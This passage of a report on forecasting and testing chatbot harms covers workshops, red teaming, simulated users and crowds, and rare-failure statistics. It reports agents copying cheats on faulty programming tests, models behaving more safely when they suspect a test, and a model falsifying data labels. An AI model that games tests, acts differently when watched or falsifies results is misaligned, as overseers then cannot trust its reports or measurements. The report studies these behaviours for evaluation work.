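The same group has also compared people with different kinds of knowledge. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), 52 EU residents, 52 content creators and 52 technology developers each wrote about how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. For *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos collected 100 stories about AI in legal disputes, 25 from each of four groups (citizens and legal professionals in the EU and in the US). They argue that companies assessing their own products tend to look for risks that are already known, measurable and fairly easy to fix.

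Groups of 25 can reveal large differences in emphasis, but they are too small to detect rare ideas reliably. If one lawyer in 50 would write about a particular harm, there is a 60% chance that none of 25 lawyers will mention it. A developer should not conclude from such a sample that lawyers never think of that harm.

In a larger survey, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the US scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a user asks Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. The 24 scenarios covered 12 failure modes drawn from public incident reports, and eight experts checked which failure mode each scenario illustrated. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures in how developers build and release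 a chatbot, such as collecting data improperly.

Members of the public are therefore unlikely to name training on ratings as a hazard unless someone tells them it happens. Specialists can overlook harms too. Research for Farsight, a tool described below, included interviews with ten Google employees who write instructions for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing instructions, but none of the other six did.

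Experts do not always agree with each other or with the people who write the scenarios. Li and colleagues reclassified two of their 24 scenarios after consulting the experts, and noted additional plausible failure modes for four others. If people who study AI failures can interpret the same scenario in several ways, a launch team probably will too.

### Early experiments with language models

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool meant to make imagining harms more systematic. The tool builds a table whose rows are the people an AI system affects and whose columns are the ways it might misbehave. It then turns each cell into an unfinished second-person story, ending with words such as "you may be harmed because". The table below applies the idea to the example chatbot, with invented endings.

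| Imagine you are | The chatbot confirms a false accusation | The chatbot denies a true one |
|---|---|---|
| The accused teacher | Your school suspends you. | You go on stealing, and the police later find a larger sum missing. |
| A parent | You move your child away from a good teacher. | You keep paying for school trips that never take place. |
| A platform moderator | You spend the night removing threats. | You delete accurate posts as misinformation. |

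The researchers used the tool on five systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as screening job applicants or detecting toxic posts. For each unfinished story, they collected three endings from crowd workers and three from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Ninety-eight crowd workers passed the quality checks. Of the 4,113 endings, only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. The crowd workers wrote more than GPT-3 about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes, and less about poor service and lost opportunities.

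Together, the crowd and GPT-3 described more kinds of harm than either did alone. For content moderation, the crowd described an average of 13.9 kinds per affected group, GPT-3 described 12.9, and the two combined described 18.5. But the combined set had twice as many endings as either set alone. Three more endings from crowd workers would probably have added some new kinds of harm too, and the study does not show whether GPT-3 added more than that.

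Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI then listed harms before seeing the tool's results. All nine found plausible harms in the results that they thought they would have missed. One, for instance, had not considered the stress on content moderators. They also worried that teams would review the tool's long list instead of thinking about the problem, and would copy its answers into their reports. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly as a second check, after a team has done its own thinking.

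Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, put a similar aid inside the software for building AI applications. Farsight reads the developer's instructions to the model, displays news about related incidents, and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. The researchers tested it on 42 Google employees. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. They then used one of three aids to consider a different product, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 a simpler version, and 14 a document that combined existing guidance with a list of types of harm.

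People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference (0.1 fewer), perhaps because reading it tired some people. The tools also changed how people approached the task. Most had started by asking how the software could fail. After using Farsight, more of them started with who would use it and for what. More also considered people who don't use the software, and harms that lead to other harms.

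Seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged the additional harms to be no more likely or severe on average. Four of the raters were also authors of the study, though none knew which tool had produced which harm. The extra harms still have value, because a longer list of the same average quality contains more serious harms. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, received severity ratings of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

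Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories instead and asked people to judge them. They started from 50 types of harm to the news environment, which *Anticipating Impacts* had derived from stories written by people. GPT-4 wrote three stories about each type, then rewrote each one as if an EU rule on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The researchers discarded the stories for 11 types, mostly because GPT-4 kept writing about something else. Each of the 234 raters read three of the remaining 117 pairs of original and rewritten stories.

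On a five-point scale, the raters gave the original stories an average of 3.7 for severity and the rewritten ones 0.4 less. This does not show that labels would reduce harm, because GPT-4 made up how readers respond to the labels, and the raters judged only how bad the resulting story was. In one original story, for example, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. If a developer asked a model to rewrite a scenario with the developer's own safeguard in place, the model would likewise be making up how well the safeguard works.

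### Newer tools

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models, so these studies are weak evidence of how well current models write. Later research has focused more on tying suggestions to real events and getting staff to take the suggestions seriously.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents by the wording of their descriptions and by features such as the technology, its users and where people use it. The system shows the five closest incidents and generates scenarios, risk scores and possible mitigations, which users can correct. For the example chatbot, it might suggest an incident in which a different kind of software learned from manipulated user reports. A developer searching for "chatbot" would miss that incident.

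Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the system's recommendations to those of a generic alternative in 86% of comparisons. The 21 participants in a user study then pointed out considerations the system lacked, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. After the researchers used this feedback to add 13 features and also revised the judge's criteria, the figure rose to 91%. Because the criteria changed along with the system, the increase doesn't show how much the new features helped.

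Other researchers have used news coverage to widen the range of harms that models suggest. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* reports that open models trained further on such coverage can write high-quality descriptions of harm, judged by their coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. But journalists write more about some harms than others, so a model trained on their work may omit the harms they neglect.

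*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where "RAI" stands for responsible AI, focuses on staff who see no reason to take part in such exercises and tries to engage them with memorable "sticky stories". These stories could help more than a better list of harms if the main obstacle is that developers do not think the exercise concerns them.

### What these studies measure

These studies mostly measure how many harms people or models describe, how varied the harms are, and how severe or plausible readers find them. A developer also wants to know which of these harms will happen and which real failures the descriptions leave out.

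Counting harms can give the wrong impression of which method is better. Suppose a product has ten serious failures in its first year. One workshop listed 20 scenarios, including four of the failures, and another listed 60, including six. The second list was three times as long, but it included 60% of the failures compared with 40% for the first, and one in ten of its scenarios came true compared with one in five. The second list is better if reviewing a scenario takes a few minutes, but perhaps not if each one needs a week of testing.

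Plausibility ratings don't solve this, because a detailed story can seem plausible even if it is very unlikely. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, the originals scored 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility and the rewritten versions scored almost the same, although their endings often differed. At most, such ratings help a team remove absurd scenarios.

Simply comparing predictions with later events can also mislead. If the team predicts that organised users will manipulate the ratings and then removes the rating buttons, the prediction will not come true even though it was useful. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people a description of an existing product whose failures are on record but unfamiliar to them. For a language model, the failures must have happened after its training data ended. Otherwise, a model asked about Tay could repeat accounts of what happened from its training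 data.

The collection behind RiskLens includes 346 incidents up to October 2024 and 1,688 added between then and June 2026. Tang and colleagues used the later period to check whether the judge still preferred their system's recommendations for newer products, and it did in 85% of comparisons. It would be more informative to give the system only the earlier incidents and see whether its scenarios match the later ones. A developer can make a similar check by comparing forecasts based on past conversations with what happens in a limited release.

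### What people and models leave out

Language models tend to repeat themselves when the request is broad. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times for a story about harm to well-being, nine of the stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Asking for each type of harm by name produced more variety, but GPT-4 still turned physical harm into anxiety and paranoia. It also wrote no usable stories about discrimination, which the researchers suspect was due to OpenAI's efforts to prevent toxic output. Asking by name also requires people to have already listed the types of harm. A newer model may repeat itself less, and a developer can check this by making the same request ten times and counting the different scenarios.

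People and models also describe harms too vaguely to test. In AHA!, both the crowd and GPT-3 produced such harms for all five systems. For example, "The chatbot will reduce trust in medicine" doesn't suggest what to test, even if it is true. The team could test a more specific claim, such as that 200 organised ratings would make the chatbot stop recommending a vaccine to parents who ask about it. In the Farsight study, participants had to write down who would suffer each harm and how, which is a simple way to make people more specific.

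The people who might suffer most are often absent from these studies. *My Future with My Chatbot* excluded anyone who did not speak fluent English, and recruited from an online panel that is hard to reach for people with few digital skills. The crowd workers in AHA! all lived in North America, and about two thirds of those who gave their age were under 40. While listing harms, one Farsight participant noticed that they had been thinking only about the US, and had not considered that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones. Asking a language model to play the missing people is a poor substitute for including them, since models can reproduce stereotypes about them.

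Malicious individuals appear in these scenarios without much prompting. Buçinca and colleagues did not design AHA! to cover malicious use, but its results included bad actors for all five systems. In one example, someone sends toxic emails from a colleague's account to get the colleague fired. Some writers in *My Future with My Chatbot* described people spreading misinformation or cheating in exams.

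Organised manipulation of the chatbot itself is much harder to find. Kieslich and colleagues do not report it among the impacts from the 106 stories, only two of which were set in politics. When Barnett and colleagues asked GPT-4 about security, only half of the stories it wrote were relevant, and all of those were about hacking. The closest case comes from Farsight, which suggested that moderators might use a toxicity detector and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. A participant combined the two ideas and predicted that hate groups would send moderators death threats. That scenario involves an organised group, but the group threatens the moderators rather than manipulating the software.

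The tasks probably explain much of this. A story about a personal chatbot usually has one user and one chatbot, and AHA! starts from mistakes the system might make. Li and colleagues left out a failure mode about hostile prompts because it overlapped with others on their list. People might readily imagine organised groups if asked about a public chatbot whose readers can retrain it. Until researchers test this, a developer should not expect such scenarios to come up unprompted.

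### A workshop procedure

None of these studies tested a complete workshop, but their findings support the following steps, which the example chatbot's developer could complete in about a day.

1. Send participants one page on what the chatbot does, where its replies appear and what can change them, including ratings and web pages. The public is unlikely to know about the ratings otherwise. Leave out any list of harms, so that the first round shows what people think of by themselves.

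2. Invite people for what they know. Suppose one in 20 members of the public would think of a false rumour about a teacher, but half of all teachers would. Twenty members of the public then have a 64% chance of producing the scenario, and three teachers have an 88% chance. The team should also invite a platform moderator, someone who reads the replies in another language, and staff who know how the model learns from ratings.

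3. Give everyone 45 minutes to write a story alone, with a place, characters and events that lead to harm. Ask only for harms, because people who may choose will often write about benefits. Let staff submit their stories anonymously, in case they are reluctant to criticise the product in front of their managers.

4. Spend the next hour on prompts. Start with a table of affected people and possible misbehaviour, then ask about high-stakes uses, deliberate misuse and harms that lead to other harms. Finally, go through the layers of the social ecosystem, from the single conversation to other AI agents, and ask at each one what 200 people acting together could do.

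5. Bring in a language model and a collection of past incidents only after people have finished their own lists. Ask the model about one cell or layer at a time, and stop when it begins to repeat itself. Add a suggestion only if someone in the room is willing to defend it, or the list will grow faster than anyone can review it.

6. Rewrite each idea as a risk scenario that names the cause, the failure mode, the person harmed and the harm. Merge duplicates. If nobody can say who would be harmed, ask the person who proposed the idea to make it more specific before discarding it.

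7. Have at least three people rate severity and likelihood separately, including someone from the group at risk. Keep the individual scores. If one person gives a severity of 1 and another gives a 4, ask both what they are picturing, since an average of 2.5 would hide the fact that they may have imagined different events.

8. Decide who will act on each scenario and what they will do. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) uses such pairs of people and actions to plan mitigations. Here, the safety team might agree to test organised ratings before the launch date. Some Farsight users felt anxious after seeing a list of harms they could do nothing about, and a named next step may prevent this.

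9. Save the dated list, and record whether each scenario came from staff, outsiders, a prompt or a language model. After the launch, the team can see who foresaw the failures that occurred or that it prevented, and invite more such people to the next workshop.

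## Tests with attackers, simulated users and simulated crowds

A workshop produces a list of scenarios but doesn't show whether the chatbot would behave as they describe. To find out, the developer can ask people to attack the chatbot, or use programs to simulate individual users or crowds.

### Turning a scenario into a test

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to teenagers who raise mental health problems, using a procedure that also suits other subjects. Clinicians filled in a form for each case, covering the teenager's age and situation, what they wanted from the conversation, their opening message, facts they might reveal later, and what a safe reply should include. A second clinician checked that the case sounded realistic.

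The researchers then ran each conversation to a point where the teenager could react in several ways, copied it, and continued each copy with a different reaction. For example, when a chatbot refused a request, the teenager might accept the refusal, rephrase the request or push back. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could see how much the reaction mattered.

The table turns the false accusation against the schoolteacher into a test of this kind.

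| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Actor | A parent who has seen the rumour and half believes it |
| Aim | Get the chatbot to confirm that the teacher stole the money |
| Setting | A private copy of the platform with an invented teacher, where a search finds 0, 3 or 30 posts making the accusation |
| Length | Up to six exchanges |
| Reaction to a cautious answer | The parent accepts it, rephrases the question, or insists that everybody knows |
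| Failure | The chatbot states or implies as fact that the teacher stole |
| Partial failure | It repeats the accusation as something people are saying, without adding that nobody has confirmed it |
| Runs | 200 for each of the nine combinations, or 1,800 in all |

The team should define failure before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to excuse borderline replies. The definition should include excessive caution. In a pilot by NIST (2025), an application broke its rules if it gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information. The example chatbot would fail if it refused to tell the parent how to raise a concern with the school.

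Each combination needs many runs because a chatbot's answers vary, as Mistral's did about the village of Volnoye. For example, with thirty posts, the chatbot might fail in 3% of runs when the parent accepts a cautious answer and in 12% when the parent insists. Single runs would probably miss this difference.

Few teams can read 1,800 conversations, so a language model usually grades them, and the team has to check its grades. Mock and colleagues had ten clinicians review 30 conversations. The model they chose as judge agreed with the clinicians' majority in 91% of cases, but most of those cases only concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies where one did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

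Experts also disagree with each other. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbots' replies were. The clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with the automated judge's. An automated judge can therefore agree with an expert as well as a second expert would and still give only a rough rating of any single reply.

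The team can also check that the test itself works. The software researchers interviewed in *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (Frances, 2026) recommend trying it on cases with a known answer. The developer could instruct a copy of the example chatbot to treat every post it reads as true, and check that this copy fails the test.

One scenario can support several kinds of test. NIST tested its meal-planning scenario with fixed prompts (such as a request for a hamburger recipe that allows for a nut allergy), with attackers who tried to get recipes containing forbidden ingredients, and with ordinary people planning a meal. In NIST's example scores, where 10 is the highest risk, a meal planner scored 6.3 on the fixed prompts, 3.4 with attackers and 2.8 with ordinary users. A travel planner scored 0.7, 2.9 and 2.4 on the same kinds of test. A developer who used only fixed prompts would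 have missed most of the travel planner's problems.

### Red teaming

Red teamers get a goal and choose how to reach it. They may be security researchers, experts in a subject such as medicine, or people who know how a particular group behaves online. For the teacher scenario, a moderator who has dealt with school rumours would be at least as useful as a programmer.

Red teamers' freedom makes them good at finding failures that nobody has listed. They might discover that the example chatbot won't confirm the rumour when asked directly but will write a news summary that treats it as true. NIST asks its red teamers afterwards whether they saw harmful results outside the scenario, which is an easy way to collect such discoveries. But Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that human red teaming is labour-intensive and hard to standardise, and that testers may settle on familiar tricks that ordinary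 users would never try.

A red team's results do not measure how often a chatbot will fail in use. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a two-day exercise. Eighty researchers with four days would probably have found more in the same systems. The count also does not measure how many ordinary users would ever try any of these methods.

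The attack success rate, which is successes divided by attempts, depends heavily on the test procedure, although it looks more like a failure rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. Some count an attack as successful if it works on the first try, and others if any of many tries works. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, so the same chatbot could score 2% or 64%. The rate also depends on which harmful requests the testers choose and how strictly they judge the replies.

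A test that finds no failures can be strong or weak evidence of safety, depending on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps the developer distinguish those two rates.

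If the example chatbot falsely accuses someone in 3 of every million replies, the developer would need about a million ordinary test replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one accusation. Skilled attackers can provide evidence much faster. Suppose a red team can break 90% of unsafe chatbots and 10% of safe ones. Its failure to break a new chatbot is nine times as likely if the chatbot is safe as if it is unsafe. A team that breaks 90% of both kinds is just as good at breaking unsafe chatbots, but its failure to break one is no evidence that the chatbot is safe. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a developer could learn the percentages for its own team only by having the team attack chatbots whose faults are already known.

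### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a particular person. It can hold the same long conversation hundreds of times, and developers can use it to study situations that might harm a real person.

Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, especially with simulated users prone to mania or psychosis. Simulated users without a vulnerability drew less concerning replies. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its next five replies were less concerning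 too. The nine models are now old, but this last result suggests that newer ones could be made safer by catching the first bad reply before it affects later ones.

The researchers had told the simulated users to steer towards a failure, and a conversation ended once they got one. The results therefore show how chatbots can fail with vulnerable people, but give little indication of how often they do. The researchers also tested the models directly, without the instructions, filters and memory that a finished product adds. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients instead messaged working medical chatbots over WhatsApp. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly told the patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without giving new information.

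Mock and colleagues ran a larger test, with 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots. In half of them, a system prompt told the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first. The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43% to 25%. The failure rate for encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the prompt failed to reduce one of the most dangerous failures.

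Without the prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for diagnosing mental illness and for help with substance misuse, and by about 10 for advice on medication. These comparisons are more informative than the overall failure rate, which is high partly because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the roughly nine versions of that scenario.

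The value of such tests depends on whether the simulated users behave like real ones. Weilnhammer's clinicians gave the simulated exchanges an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism. Clinicians also judged the simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. Even a realistic simulated user may not follow its instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found that in most conversations the simulated users revealed either more or less about their suicidal thoughts than the researchers had specified.

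Comparisons with real users have found larger problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They gave all their details at once, were rarely uncertain, and quietly changed course after the agent made a mistake, when a real customer would have complained. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 93. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports similar faults in simulated users, including too much praise for the chatbot.

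Simulated users work better when they are trained on real conversations. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator on up to 160,000 sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They then trained a second model to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, and used its output to make the simulator more convincing. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, failure rates in simulated conversations correlated with real failure rates at 0.82 for one of the trained simulators, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o when it was only prompted to play a user. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. The method also requires many real conversations, which a developer preparing its first chatbot does not have.

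Such a developer might get some of the benefit by giving simulated users detailed characters. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave simulators profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, and the simulators' ratings of AI assistants correlated with people's at about 0.7. But the tasks were maths tutoring and writing documents, where users have less reason to be hostile or evasive than a parent pressing the example chatbot about a rumour.

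### Simulated crowds

Some failures appear only when AI agents can see what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such failure in 17 experiments whose design and main analysis were preregistered. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' code, with anything that passed the tests labelled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

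In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Contagion depends heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, even though those networks also had a planted cheater.

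The gap between 44% and 2% may also overstate the influence of neighbours, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. In some networks, for example, honest agents posted warnings, which would reduce cheating by both an agent and its neighbours. An experiment in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw gives clearer evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

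Correcting a cheat afterwards gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but once someone had, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, used only programming tasks, and ran 14 of the 17 experiments on one model. Still, a developer who tested that model without other agents would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and missed what it did in a team. Developers whose agents will meet other agents should therefore test them when they can see other agents' work, including bad work that appears to have succeeded.

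For the example chatbot, the developer could add another company's bot to the teacher test and have it confirm the accusation in the same thread. The bot's reply could have no likes in one version, thousands in another, and a correction attached in a third. Repeating a rumour is different from breaking a rule about code, so the chatbot may not copy the other bot at all. If it does, and the correction makes little difference, the developer could remove corrected replies from what the chatbot reads. Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading.

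Simulated crowds can also include organised attackers. To test its monitoring, the developer could hide 200 coordinated accounts among simulated ordinary readers and see whether the alarms go off. It could then make the test harder using the traits by which Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm. The accounts might first repeat the same behaviour on a fixed schedule, then get separate identities and memories, and finally change tactics when their ratings stop having an effect. The developer should also run the simulation without attackers to count false alarms.

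### Simulated platforms and real behaviour

Researchers have built whole social platforms populated by language models. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* to find out which changes to the feed would increase interest in reliable news. They showed 13,835 agents real Twitter posts, 40 at a time, and let them like, comment, repost or follow.

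They compared one of the changes, adding more news, with an earlier experiment on human YouTube users. In that experiment, the share of news rose by 12 percentage points in people's feeds and by 16 in what they watched, or 1.36 points of viewing for each point added to the feed. The simulated agents' engagement with news rose by 1.33 points for each point added in one version and 1.11 in another. The similarity is encouraging, but this is only one comparison, it matches watching videos with reacting to posts, and the raw effects were smaller in the simulation.

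The simulation's largest effect has no such check. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised news from 1% of the agents' reactions to 41%. But even in unmodified feeds, the agents gave 70% of their reactions to the first three posts. People also favour posts at the top, but they scroll, whereas a model receives all 40 posts as one text and may give more weight to the beginning. If the example chatbot's developer used such a simulation to decide where on the page to show corrections, the results might mostly reflect how models process text.

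Simulated people also tend to be too alike. Most of the studies that checked found less variation among them than among real people, according to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025). This is a serious fault in a test of ratings. Suppose 1,000 simulated readers each rate 1% of replies, while in a real crowd of 1,000, 10 readers rate everything and 990 rate nothing. The average reader rates 1% of replies in both crowds, but 10 people control all the ratings in the second.

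Asking whether a simulation looks plausible will not reveal such errors. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes this weakness as part of a "validation crisis". *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on the real one, looking at activity, who replied to whom, topics and toxicity. Using many periods shows how much the real forum varies from month to month, and so how closely a simulation can be expected to match it. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) argues that researchers should check realism in the particular setting they are simulating. A simulation that matches an English technology forum may be a poor guide to how parents discuss a school in Spanish.

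### Cost, and models that recognise a test

Simulation is attractive mainly because it is faster than testing with people. Human testers would need about 5,400 hours to hold the conversations in SAFE-Teen at ten minutes each. It makes sense for programs to run the many variants of known scenarios, and for people to find new attacks, check a sample of the grades, and use the chatbot for ordinary tasks. NIST includes ordinary use in its testing to learn whether harm occurs, how often and to whom.

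Test results may be too favourable if the model recognises that it is being tested, however many tests the developer runs. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If a model behaved this way and recognised half of its tests, the developer would measure a failure rate of about 32% when the rate in use was 39%.

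It is unclear how much of that difference comes from recognising a test, since the episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to handle safely. In one episode the model wrote that the right behaviour was perhaps to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research with mixed results. Some experimenters changed how safely models behaved by altering the models' awareness of being tested, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Others added remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and found little effect on the models' answers.

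A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot noticed the audit, but they could judge only from what the chatbots wrote. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by running them through the finished product and including ordinary spelling mistakes, irrelevant posts and users who sometimes lose interest. They can also replay real conversations, which models recognise as tests less often.

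## Forecasts from past conversations and limited release

Replaying real conversations also lets a developer estimate how often a chatbot will fail in ordinary use. But a failure can be too rare to appear in a test and still happen every day after release. Suppose the example chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 replies. A test with 10,000 typical prompts has about a 90% chance of missing this failure. After launch, at a million replies a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

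A test without failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. If the chatbot fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the example chatbot could still fail 300 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million replies without a failure.

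The rule accounts only for chance in sampling. It assumes the test prompts resemble real ones, the grader catches every failure, and the model behaves in the test as it would in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that checks models for deception. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.015%, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not treat its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

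### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly high-water marks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same branch of statistics to chatbots. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, each prompt has some chance of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. Elicitation probabilities show how likely a harmful answer was even when an ordinary test would record no failure.

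Suppose the developer of the example chatbot tests 1,000 prompts about local rumours. Each of the riskiest ten has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a false accusation, and the single riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Jones and colleagues assume that, for the riskiest prompts, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here it has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a false accusation about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern only to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

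To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

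A factor of ten is a wide margin, but counting failures in a small test would often give zero. The method can also show how tiny risks add up. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or people who find new uses for it. They also tested models that are now old and extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

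Newer methods make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that samples answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times more likely from the copy than from the original. The original's rate is then 10% divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples, the developer would see about 50 harmful answers from the copy but probably none from the original.

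*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, also uses a less safe version of the model, but mixes it with the original in varying proportions and extrapolates back to the original alone. A commenter on the paper objected that the two versions may fail in different ways. If the original occasionally calls users "buffoon" but the unsafe version usually says "numbskull", mixing in more of the unsafe version shows how fast "numbskull" becomes common but doesn't measure how often users will see "buffoon".

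To estimate how often users will see a rare behaviour, a developer needs prompts from real users as well as a sound statistical method. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measure rare behaviour in stages. They keep a fixed share of the worst cases, generate more like them, and repeat. Three stages that each keep a tenth reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models write extremely long answers. But a program assembles their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

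### The five steps of deployment simulation

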